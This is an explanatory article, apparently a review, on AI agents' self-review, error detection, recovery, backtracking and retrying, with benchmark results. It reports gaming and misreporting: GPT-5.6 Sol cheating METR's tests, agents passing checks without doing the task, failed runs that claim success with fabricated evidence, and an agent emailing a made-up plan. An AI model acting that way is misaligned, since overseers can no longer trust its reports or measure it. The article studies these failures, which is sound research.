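An agent that knows how a check works may find a way to pass it without doing the task. This may be why five of the six models had lower average results when the Atari researchers showed them the hidden check's numerical scores, though results again varied widely between runs.

Gaming can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) reported that it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same scaffold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Under that rule, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. If those runs counted as successes, it was over 270 hours. If they were left out, it was 71 hours, according to R&D World, with a confidence interval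 from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. A scaffold that records only whether a check passed would count every successful cheat as finished work.

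## Finding mistakes without outside feedback

Many tasks come with no test to run. A scaffold can still have the model look for mistakes in its own work, and researchers often run together three ways of doing so. In the restaurant-bill example, where the model's first edit rounded every share up, they would look like this:

- **Rereading.** The scaffold asks the model, in the same conversation, to go over its edit again.
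- **Fresh-context review.** The scaffold opens a new conversation with the same model, shows it only the complaint and the edit, and asks for faults.
- **Evidence gathering.** The model uses tools to look for facts that could prove the edit wrong, for instance by splitting 10.00 three ways and adding up the shares.

Only rereading and fresh-context review are self-review. Neither gives the model new information about the task, so any improvement has to come from what the model already knows or from the extra computation. Evidence gathering adds information, so its success doesn't show that a model can find its mistakes by reasoning alone.

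### Self-Refine and Reflexion

The first results looked very good. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks and three models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4), scores rose by about 20 points on average.

Some of those points measure preference rather than correctness. On the dialogue task, GPT-4's rise from 25.4 to 74.6 means evaluators preferred the revised reply about three times as often as the original. On maths word problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, the three models gained between 0 and 0.2 points. For 94% of the maths answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points, so failure to detect errors was a large part of the problem.

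After each failed attempt, the agent in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) wrote a note on what went wrong and tried again with the note in its context. It completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks, 22 percentage points more than the baseline. It also gained 20 points on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and reached 91% on the coding benchmark HumanEval, against 80% for GPT-4.

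All of these results relied on more than the model's self-review to detect failures. In the household tasks, a fixed rule flagged runs that repeated an action or went past 30 steps. For code, the agent ran tests it had written. On HotpotQA, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent retry only if its answer was wrong.

### How oracle stopping inflates a result

The HotpotQA procedure is an example of oracle stopping, in which the model revises an answer only if an answer key shows that it is wrong. The model therefore can't change a right answer to a wrong one.

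Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 five-option questions correctly, and a guesser then revises the answers by randomly picking options not yet tried. With oracle stopping, the guesser changes only the 25 wrong answers. It fixes a quarter of them in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, which raises the score to 87.5 even though the guesser can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Without the answer key, it would have to change every answer or none, and changing all of them once would leave about 6 correct.

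In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the same tasks with and without the answer key, for up to two rounds of self-correction. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With oracle stopping | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
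| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7%, but the guesser would have reached 87.9% from the same starting point, so nearly all of the gain could have come from guessing. GPT-4 scored below the 91% that the guesser would have reached, probably because it tended to keep its first answer.

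Without the answer key, every score fell. Some of the drops are too small to mean much, because Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions from each of the two larger sets and 100 from HotpotQA. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is too large to be noise, and Huang and colleagues think the request to review an answer pushed the model towards another plausible option. Llama-2, a weaker model, started at 62.0% on GSM8K and scored between 43.5% and 58.0% after its first review, depending on how the request was worded.

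### Fair starting points and equal cost

A weak first prompt can also make self-review look useful. One Self-Refine task asks for text that includes a long list of given words, and Madaan and colleagues reported that refinement raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions from the feedback prompt into the first prompt. A single call then scored 81.8%, and refinement lowered that to 75.1%.

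Reviews also require extra model calls, which could be used to generate new answers instead. Huang and colleagues tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers. With nine responses in total, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, applied the same accounting to programs. Their scaffold ran each program on the problem's full set of tests, then had the model explain any failure and write a repair. Since the tests had already found the error, only the explanation was self-review. With GPT-4 on a set of coding challenges, ten programs with one repair each succeeded 1.05 times as often as the same total number of independent programs. For two programs with ten repairs each, the figure was 0.97.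 When human programmers wrote the explanations instead of GPT-4, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

By 2024, researchers had published many positive and many negative results on self-correction. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, sorted them by experimental design. They call a design unrealistic if it uses the answer key, and unfair if the model could easily have given a better first answer. For example, letting the model search the web only at the correction stage is unfair because it could have searched before answering, but letting it run code then is fair because it has to write the program first.

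Kamoi and colleagues found no major study published up to May 2024 in which a prompted model, under fair conditions, used its own feedback to improve its answers on general tasks. They made an exception for answers that can be split into parts and checked separately. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name by asking where that person was born, which is easier than the original question.

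### Errors in the model's own text

These experiments can't tell whether a model misses an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it never looks. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error in different places. In one condition the error stands in the user's message, and in the other it stands at the end of the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues. The blind spot is

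1 − (success rate after an error in its own text) / (success rate after the same error in the user's text).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error, and 28% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and some of the errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

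The term "blind spot" may be too strong. The model in Tsui's example ended its reply after the wrong answer, whereas an error in the user's message gives it a new turn to respond. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which suggests that the models could usually correct a planted error once they were made to continue.

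Natural errors are much harder for models to catch. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if the user had written them, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. If a model gets 20% of its answers wrong and this change of speaker lets it fix a tenth of those, its score rises by 2 percentage points, minus any right answers that the review makes wrong. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing work in a fresh session, hypothesizing that this removes the blind spot, but doesn't measure the blind spot directly. Explicitly asking models to look for faults might help them catch more than they did in Tsui's setup, but would probably also produce more false alarms.

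### Verify-and-refine on Olympiad proofs

The most impressive result for self-review comes from mathematics. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a scaffold for the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and turned off web search, code and all other tools. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a proof, then reviews and improves it.
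2. A new prompt has the same model act as a strict grader, which checks each step and lists the faults but may not fix them.
3. An optional further call removes false alarms from the list.
4. The model revises the proof, and the grader checks it again.
5. The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes the grader five times.

The scaffold solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 (83%, though the paper reports 85.7%). The benchmarking group MathArena had tested the same models by having each generate 32 proofs per problem and pick one for human grading. The models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively.

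Requiring a proof to pass five checks makes the filter strict. If the grader accepts a faulty proof 30% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance of five acceptances is about 0.2%. A correct proof that passes each check 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time, but rejecting it only leads to another round. The calculation fails if the grader misses the same fault every time. Huang and Yang report that the grader seldom missed a serious error, but this is an impression from long use, not a measurement.

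Some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than from finding errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning per call, and it almost always used them all on its first attempt. Each further call let it continue working on the same proof, whereas each of MathArena's 32 attempts had to finish in one call. Huang and Yang also ran the procedure as many times as they needed to get a solution, so the comparison doesn't control for the amount of computation.

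MathArena also found a gain when it independently tested the scaffold with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 mathematics competition for university students. The scaffold scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

### Checking reports and spreadsheets

A financial report has no proof steps to check, and verifying it may mean tracing figures through several files. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a scaffold for such work in which the same model that runs the agent also checks its results, without a reference answer. The verifier can open the task's files, recompute figures and run code, so it gathers evidence instead of relying on self-review.

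VeriHarness starts from ten attempts at a task. One copy of the model examines the claims the attempts disagree on and looks for evidence that settles them. Another copy tries to refute the claims they all agree on. A third reads both records, chooses the best attempt and corrects it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks of office and coding work and compared it with other ways of using the same ten attempts.

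| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Model reads all ten attempts and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Model reads attempts in pairs and picks a winner | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| Model checks attempts with tools and picks one | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness picks one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness picks one and corrects it | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Official grader picks the best | 62.7 | 63.1 |

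Reading all ten attempts in one call hardly helped. Giving the verifier tools without further guidance worked about as well as reading the attempts in pairs, which is surprising if access to evidence matters most. The rest of VeriHarness's advantage came from its procedure and its skills, which describe typical faults and how to check for them. For example, one skill has the verifier check whether a growth rate covers the years in its label.

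People wrote the skills used to get the scores in the table. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with an empty library and let Opus 4.8 write the skills itself, using graded failures on practice tasks. On new tasks, these skills raised the score by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another. The verifier had no access to the grades on the new tasks, but its skills were based on grades from similar ones. At least part of VeriHarness's benefit therefore comes from knowledge about how such work goes wrong.

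Even so, when VeriHarness only picked an attempt, it gained less than a third of what the official grader's choice would have gained. It did best when the attempts disagreed. On one benchmark, Opus 4.8's choice beat the average attempt by 6.1 points where the attempts differed and by 0.6 where they agreed. Of the values shared by all ten attempts, 34% were wrong. In about 70% of the shared errors that remained after the check, the verifier had confirmed a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

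### When recognising an error is easier than avoiding it

Self-review rests on the assumption that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) show how much this depends on the task. They had five models revise their answers without tools or outside feedback. The tasks included SAT problems, reasoning puzzles from BBEH and expert-level questions from HLE (Humanity's Last Exam). In a SAT problem, the model must find true or false values for a set of variables that satisfy every clause of a formula. Finding these values can take a long search, but checking them only requires going through the clauses.

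| Model and benchmark | Before | After | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.75% | 13.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

The last two columns give shares of all questions. On SAT, no model changed more than 2.1% from right to wrong. On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers and changed 27% of its right ones to wrong. Its score still rose slightly, but only because it started with many more wrong answers than right ones. If half of its first answers had been right, the same rates would have lowered its score by almost 6 points. The four weaker models started between 9.5% and 16.5% on HLE, which is below what guessing would score on five-option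 questions, so even random changes could have raised their scores.

Revision tended to help more on BBEH puzzles whose answers were easy to check, although language models rated how checkable they were. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with spending the same computation on fresh answers, so even the SAT gains don't show that self-review was the best use of that computation. None of their models is among today's strongest. Models trained to reason at length may also review their work before they give a first answer, which would leave fewer mistakes for a separate review to find.

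A check is easier than the task when it replaces a search with a calculation, as in SAT, or breaks a long answer into parts that the model can judge one at a time, as in a proof. It is no easier when the model has to redo all the work, as when it recalculated a whole running total in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Checking also doesn't help much when the mistake comes from a missing fact or a misreading that the model would repeat.

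## From noticing an error to repairing it

Catching a mistake is only the start of recovery. A symptom has to appear, such as a failed test or a missing file, and the agent has to recognise that something is wrong. It then has to trace the cause, undo the damage, act again and confirm that the result is right. This was easy in the restaurant-bill example because the test failed right after the faulty edit, and the next edit replaced the faulty one. On a longer task, the cause may be dozens of steps back, and later work may depend on it.

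If each of these six stages succeeds 80% of the time, only about 26% of recoveries succeed. The repair share *r* in the earlier model covers everything after detection, so it can be low even for an agent that writes good fixes.

### When a run goes wrong

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, followed these stages in runs of command-line coding agents. They combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three scaffolds on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark whose tests check only the final state of the machine. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on the runs, and human annotators checked the evidence and settled every label, with two working independently on each failed run. The annotators marked three moments in a failed run: the decisive error that led to the failure, the "lock-in" after which the agent never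 got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble.

The median failed run had 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were locked into failure by about step 12, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository. Its command to enter the repository failed at step 2 without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when Git reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

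The annotators put that run's lock-in at step 6, though copying the pages into the repository might still have worked at step 23. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in means only that the agent didn't recover, not that recovery had become impossible.

They classified 57.9% of the decisive errors as epistemic, meaning the information needed to avoid the error was available but the agent ignored, forgot or misread it. Another 32.8% came from missing knowledge or skill, and 9.4% came mostly from obstacles in the environment. Epistemic errors were the largest category in all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, ranging from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus 2.

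The most common epistemic error, at 30.7% of all decisive errors, was acting on an unverified assumption. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw that the program `sudo` wasn't installed, concluded that it had no permission to create a folder, and created the folder somewhere else. It could have tested that conclusion with one command. "Available" information therefore includes facts the agent had never looked up, so the epistemic share doesn't measure how many errors an agent would catch by rereading its own work.

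Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could spot failures as they happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginning of a run and judged whether it had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. For errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, adding the requirements raised the share caught from 3% to 22%. Many of these runs looked healthy to anyone who didn't know the requirements. Even with them, the second model rarely raised an alarm before lock-in.

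### Repairing the wrong problem

Agents often make errors in successful runs too. In 71% of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent recovered from at least one error. Agents also repair many errors in runs that eventually fail. For *TRAJDEBUG*, by Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, including one per run that was critical to the failure. The agents repaired 62% of the other 331, or about four per run.

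Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mostly did after lock-in.

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
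| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gave up | 18% | 4% | 2 |

In the first group, the agent noticed that something was wrong and worked hard to fix it, but misdiagnosed the problem. Although each repair was plausible on its own, more attempts only used up more steps.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents should limit how long they spend on a recovery, but the medians of 5 steps for successful recoveries and 12 for failed ones don't establish this. A successful recovery ends when it works, whereas a failed one can continue until the agent runs out of steps, so failed recoveries would be longer even if every extra step had the same chance of success. Harder errors also take longer to fix. Choosing a limit would require knowing how many of the recoveries still going after, say, ten steps eventually succeed.

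Finding the cause of a failure is hard even with a full record of the run. Qi and colleagues asked models to identify the critical step of a failed run, which they define as the earliest step where acting correctly, and continuing correctly from there, would have led to success. On customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps, seven models that only read the run identified the exact step in 42% to 53% of cases. On SWE-bench Pro, where runs averaged 120 steps, they did so in 7% to 17%. TrajDebug, a procedure that lists the errors and tracks which ones the agent later repaired, reached 24%.

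An exact match is a strict standard, since naming a neighbouring step may be enough for a repair. The human annotators also agreed less about the SWE-bench Pro runs than about the shorter ones. Imperfect diagnoses can still help. When Qi and colleagues turned TrajDebug's diagnoses into advice for a new run of the same task, success rose by 10.8% on average.

An agent that correctly diagnoses an error may still fail to repair it. According to *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), agents called the same failed tool again after about 47% of errors, in both successful and failed runs. An agent that can't confirm a repair may also keep editing after the fix is correct. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 SWE-agent runs that failed because of poor edits. In 10.6% of them, the agent had produced a correct fix and then spoiled it with further changes.

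### Agents that inherit their own errors

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents recover from a known error by putting them back into their own failed runs. The agents worked on a simulated office worker's computer with 17 web applications. The researchers compared each failed run with a record of the correct values to find the root cause of the failure, and repaired any unrelated mistakes before it. They then replayed the run to a point 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause and let the same agent continue for up to 100 steps, without warning it of an error. The 619 failed runs gave 2,250 starting points.

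The table shows each agent's lowest and highest result across the six distances. An agent counts as successful if it completes the task in at least one of three tries. The last column gives its success on the benchmark's original tasks, from a clean start.

| Agent | Noticed the error | Completed the task | Clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16–32% | 19–26% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19–44% | 0–8% | 69% |
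| Kimi-K3 | 8–19% | 7–23% | 67% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 22–33% | 2–6% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14–26% | 0–1% | 9% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14–26% | 0–1% | 5% |

Noticing the error helped only a little. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised the error, compared with 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or corrected only some of the consequences.

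The measure of awareness probably understates the value of noticing an error, because it covers only the first three passages of the agent's reasoning after the takeover. Agents that discovered the error later were counted as unaware. Many agents also had little to notice yet, because Hu and colleagues left out starting points after the step where the error became explicit. Errors took a median of 17 steps to become explicit, and in 60% of the failures where the error ever did, it was only at the final step. An agent could have found such an error earlier by rechecking finished work, but no symptom prompted it to.

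Part of the gap between clean-start success and recovery comes from differences between the tasks. The takeover tasks chain together a median of three original tasks, and an agent's starting points come only from tasks it had already failed. A fairer baseline would be to restart the agent from the intact state just before the root cause.

Results for the strongest models also rest on few cases. Of the 2,250 starting points, only 69 came from GPT-5.5 and 139 from Claude Opus 4.8, spread over six distances. Agents saw only their 20 most recent screenshots, so at 25 steps the root cause was out of view. Between 20 and 25 steps, GPT-5.5 noticed more errors (21% instead of 16%) but completed fewer tasks (19% instead of 26%). Hu and colleagues think that the symptoms had become clearer while the cause had become harder to find. This explanation is plausible, but GPT-5.5 had only about a dozen starting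 points at each distance, so a single case may account for the drop in completed tasks.

### Training on recoveries

Hu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-35B on 8,577 successful recoveries. To produce these, they had the same model continue from a faulty state with a hint about the error, kept the first continuation that completed the task, and removed the hint. When the model failed even with the most detailed hint, a teacher model took over. As a control, they trained another copy on the same amount of text from runs of the same tasks that went well from the start.

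| Training data | Noticed its error | Recovered | Clean start, MyPCBench | Clean start, Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

MyPCBench contains the tasks that the researchers used to build the longer ones, and Odysseys consists of tasks on live websites outside the training environment.

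Training on recoveries made the model much better at noticing errors but hardly better at finishing a task after one. It earned more partial credit, with an average score of 16.1% compared with 5.0%. Completed tasks increased most when the model started without an error, perhaps because it now corrected small mistakes before they spread. But some of the recoveries came from the teacher, so the model may also have learned general skills from it that weren't available in the control.

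The trained model also did better than Kimi-K3 on Kimi-K3's own failures when it took over right after the root cause (16.6% against 11.6%). The advantage was gone when it took over 15 or more steps after the root cause.

### When detection is the harder part

In other settings, agents can easily repair errors but fail to notice them. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs that do a recurring job without calling a model and include checks to report when the program's assumptions no longer hold. They then changed the environment and looked at cases where a program lost more than half its performance.

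The checks written by Codex, running a GPT-6.1 model, missed 52% of these failures in the arcade game Seaquest, 64% in a task of adding and removing servers, and 89% in AppWorld, where the program compiles a daily report from several apps. The researchers still called the agent on every failure, without telling it what had changed. It repaired all 37 missed failures in the server task and all 55 in AppWorld. In Seaquest, it repaired 69 of 77 missed failures, though these came from a partly different set than the one used for the 52% figure.

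Codex had three advantages that the desktop agents lacked: the call itself was a hint that something might be wrong, the agent could run the program repeatedly under the new conditions, and a bad repair did no lasting damage. These advantages weren't enough for every model, since repairs by Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B mostly failed in the server task.

Codex's checks may have missed so many failures because the agent didn't know what the checks were for. In a further test, Cao and colleagues told it that it would be called again only if a check failed. The share of missed failures then fell from 69% to 6% in new Seaquest programs and from 95% to zero in AppWorld. Three open models given the same information still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

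### Going back to an earlier state

Undoing damage is simplest when the scaffold has saved an earlier state that the agent can return to, which is called backtracking. Version control can return the files in a repository to an earlier commit, and a virtual machine can return a whole computer to a snapshot. The agent still has to choose how far back to go. It needs a state saved before the error, but going back further than necessary discards good work. Backtracking restores only what the saved state covers. For example, returning a repository to an earlier commit does not undo changes the agent has since made to a database.

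*BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a scaffold for desktop tasks, keeps snapshots of earlier states but returns to them through ordinary mouse and keyboard actions. It treats a task as a depth-first search, in which the agent follows one path until it gets stuck, then returns to the nearest earlier point with untried options and takes one of them. A planner divides the task into subtasks, an executor clicks and types, and a tracker decides after each action whether to continue, go back or stop. To go back, the executor uses the history of the run to work out which actions lead to the earlier screen. The tracker then checks whether the executor has reached that screen, and the planner makes a new plan that avoids the failed path.

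On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, BEAP-Agent backtracked at least once in 35.8% of tasks. Its attempts to backtrack took 2.72 steps on average, and 65.5% of them reached a valid earlier state. The true success rate may be lower, because the tracker determines whether an attempt has worked, and a screen can look right even when the data behind it has changed.

Returning to a valid state did not often lead to a completed task. The full scaffold solved 28.2% of tasks, compared with 26.3% without backtracking. That difference is about seven tasks, although the scaffold backtracked in about 132, and it is small enough to be chance. Removing the tracker, which triggers backtracking but also follows progress and updates the plan, reduced the score to 23.6%.

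### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent can't undo sending a message. Hu and colleagues describe a failure in which GPT-5.5 had to summarise a project document and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It made up a work plan with a deadline of June 26 and sent it without ever opening the document. In another failure, EvoCUA-32B counted nine award categories in a document that listed ten, and ordered nine trophies. A later check could have exposed either error, but the agent could then only have sent a correction or tried to change the order, and both would depend on other people.

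Irreversible actions have to be checked before they are taken. *StateWise* (2026) describes a recovery procedure that does this for agents that rely on stored records. When the agent proposes an action with effects outside the system, the procedure identifies the records the decision depends on and looks for evidence about them. It corrects any that are wrong, out of date or meant for another situation, and then plans the action again. A scaffold can also delay irreversible actions, for instance by keeping every email as a draft until the end of the task.

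This limits how far the results from software repair apply to other settings. In a repository, an agent can make a wrong edit, see a test fail and revert the edit with almost no effort. The same test result would be much less useful if the first edit had already reached customers.

### What recorded runs reveal about causes

Recorded runs show how often errors occur, when they become visible and what agents do next, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Zhao and colleagues found error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. However, the agent responded to at least one signal before lock-in in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. They infer that recovery depends on acting on the signals.

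That may be true, but the comparison would look similar even if responding made little difference. In failed runs, the first sign usually came after lock-in, so many agents had nothing to respond to before then. The annotators also identified lock-in in hindsight, by checking whether the run later recovered, so a response that worked would have helped to put the run in the successful group.

Comparisons of failed and successful runs can mislead when the tasks differ in difficulty. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones. Agents take longer on hard tasks and fail them more often, so this pattern doesn't show that long runs cause failure. When the researchers compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs tended to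 be longer.

The second comparison has its own weakness, because the agents differ. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents which gathered more context before editing and spent more of their steps on validation succeeded more often. These habits depended much more on the agent than on the task, so a stronger model may test more and succeed more without the testing causing the success. Cause and effect can also be reversed. In *Coherence Collapse*, repeated confused editing accounted for 10.5% of failures among the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% among the longest, but the paper notes that the agents probably ran longer because they were confused.

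Replaying runs is a better test. A researcher can return to the step that annotators consider decisive, substitute a correct action, let the agent continue several times, and compare the results with replays that keep the original action. Measuring how much it helps to recognise an error also requires an experiment, because agents may recognise the obvious errors that are also easiest to fix. Hu and colleagues wrote a version of their takeover prompt that warns the agent of a serious earlier error, but they report results only for runs without the warning. Giving the warning in a random half of the takeovers would show how much of the agent's difficulty lies in noticing the error and how much lies in the steps that follow.

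## Retrying and choosing among attempts

An agent that can't repair a failed run can abandon it and start the task again. This works only if at least one attempt succeeds and the scaffold submits a successful one. Researchers call the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt "coverage", and picking the correct attempt is called "selection".

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

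1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Random guessing on five-option questions gives the same chance, so high coverage is evidence of ability only when correct answers are hard to guess.

### Coverage on real tasks

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt was a complete agent run, they stopped at 250. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, using the Moatless Tools scaffold, solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

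These are large gains, but much smaller than the formula predicts. If every issue had a 15.9% chance of success, five attempts would have covered 58% of them and 250 attempts practically all. Coverage grew more slowly because the model solves some issues nearly every time and others almost never, much as agents in METR's repeated runs usually either always succeeded or always failed. Retrying doesn't help when the chance of success is zero. Eight small open models from the Pythia family solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, perhaps because they had seen little code in training.

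Retrying also becomes less efficient as tasks get longer, because each new attempt discards the correct steps along with the wrong one. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of error at each step, an agent that repairs none of its errors needs about 39 attempts for a 50% chance of completing a 200-step task at least once, while an agent that repairs 60% of them needs about three.

### Picking the right attempt

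Brown and colleagues relied on oracle feedback, counting an issue as solved if any of the 250 patches passed the official tests. (The tests were also unreliable for 11.3% of the issues, sometimes giving different results for the same patch, though leaving those issues out changed little.)

Without an answer key, most of the benefit disappeared. On a set of competition maths problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then picked one answer per problem by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), or by a combination of the two. The best result rose from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that appears once in a hundred attempts, and the reward model didn't select it either.

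Selection is still a problem for newer models. When VeriHarness picked one of ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, its choice gained less than a third as much as the official grader's choice would have.

### The ceiling set by an imperfect check

A scaffold with a check can keep retrying until the check accepts an answer. Suppose that the check accepts every correct answer and a share *b* of the wrong ones. However long the scaffold continues, the chance that the accepted answer is right can't exceed

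*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

This is the earlier formula for how much a passing test proves, applied to a test with no false alarms. Retrying makes it more likely that some answer passes, but doesn't make a passing answer more trustworthy.

| Success rate of one attempt | 1% of wrong answers accepted | 10% accepted | 50% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 20% | 96% | 71% | 33% |
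| 2% | 67% | 17% | 4% |

If a check accepts 10% of wrong answers, an agent that succeeds 2% of the time can reach a success rate of at most 17% by retrying. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time does better with one attempt and no check.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real models. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems that each have a version with many more tests. They used the original tests to accept or reject each program, and the larger set to judge whether the accepted programs were correct. The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. For many of the weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of retries could have raised them to that rate.

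Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the problems less well and write fragile programs that pass thin tests. They may be right, but the ceiling formula predicts the same pattern even if the test catches the same share of every model's wrong programs, because weaker models submit more of them. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. The experiment also left out false alarms, which lower the ceiling further. If the check in the 71% example also rejected half of the correct answers, the ceiling would be 56%.

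### Why later attempts are less reliable

The formula treats all tasks as equally hard. When they aren't, an answer accepted on a late attempt is less likely to be right than one accepted on the first, because the easy tasks are soon finished and mostly hard ones remain.

Stroebl and colleagues use a simple model of this kind to describe Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and Llama solves them 13% of the time. The check accepts all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. The values below follow from these numbers.

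| Attempt | Tasks still without an accepted program | Chance that a program accepted now is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 42% |

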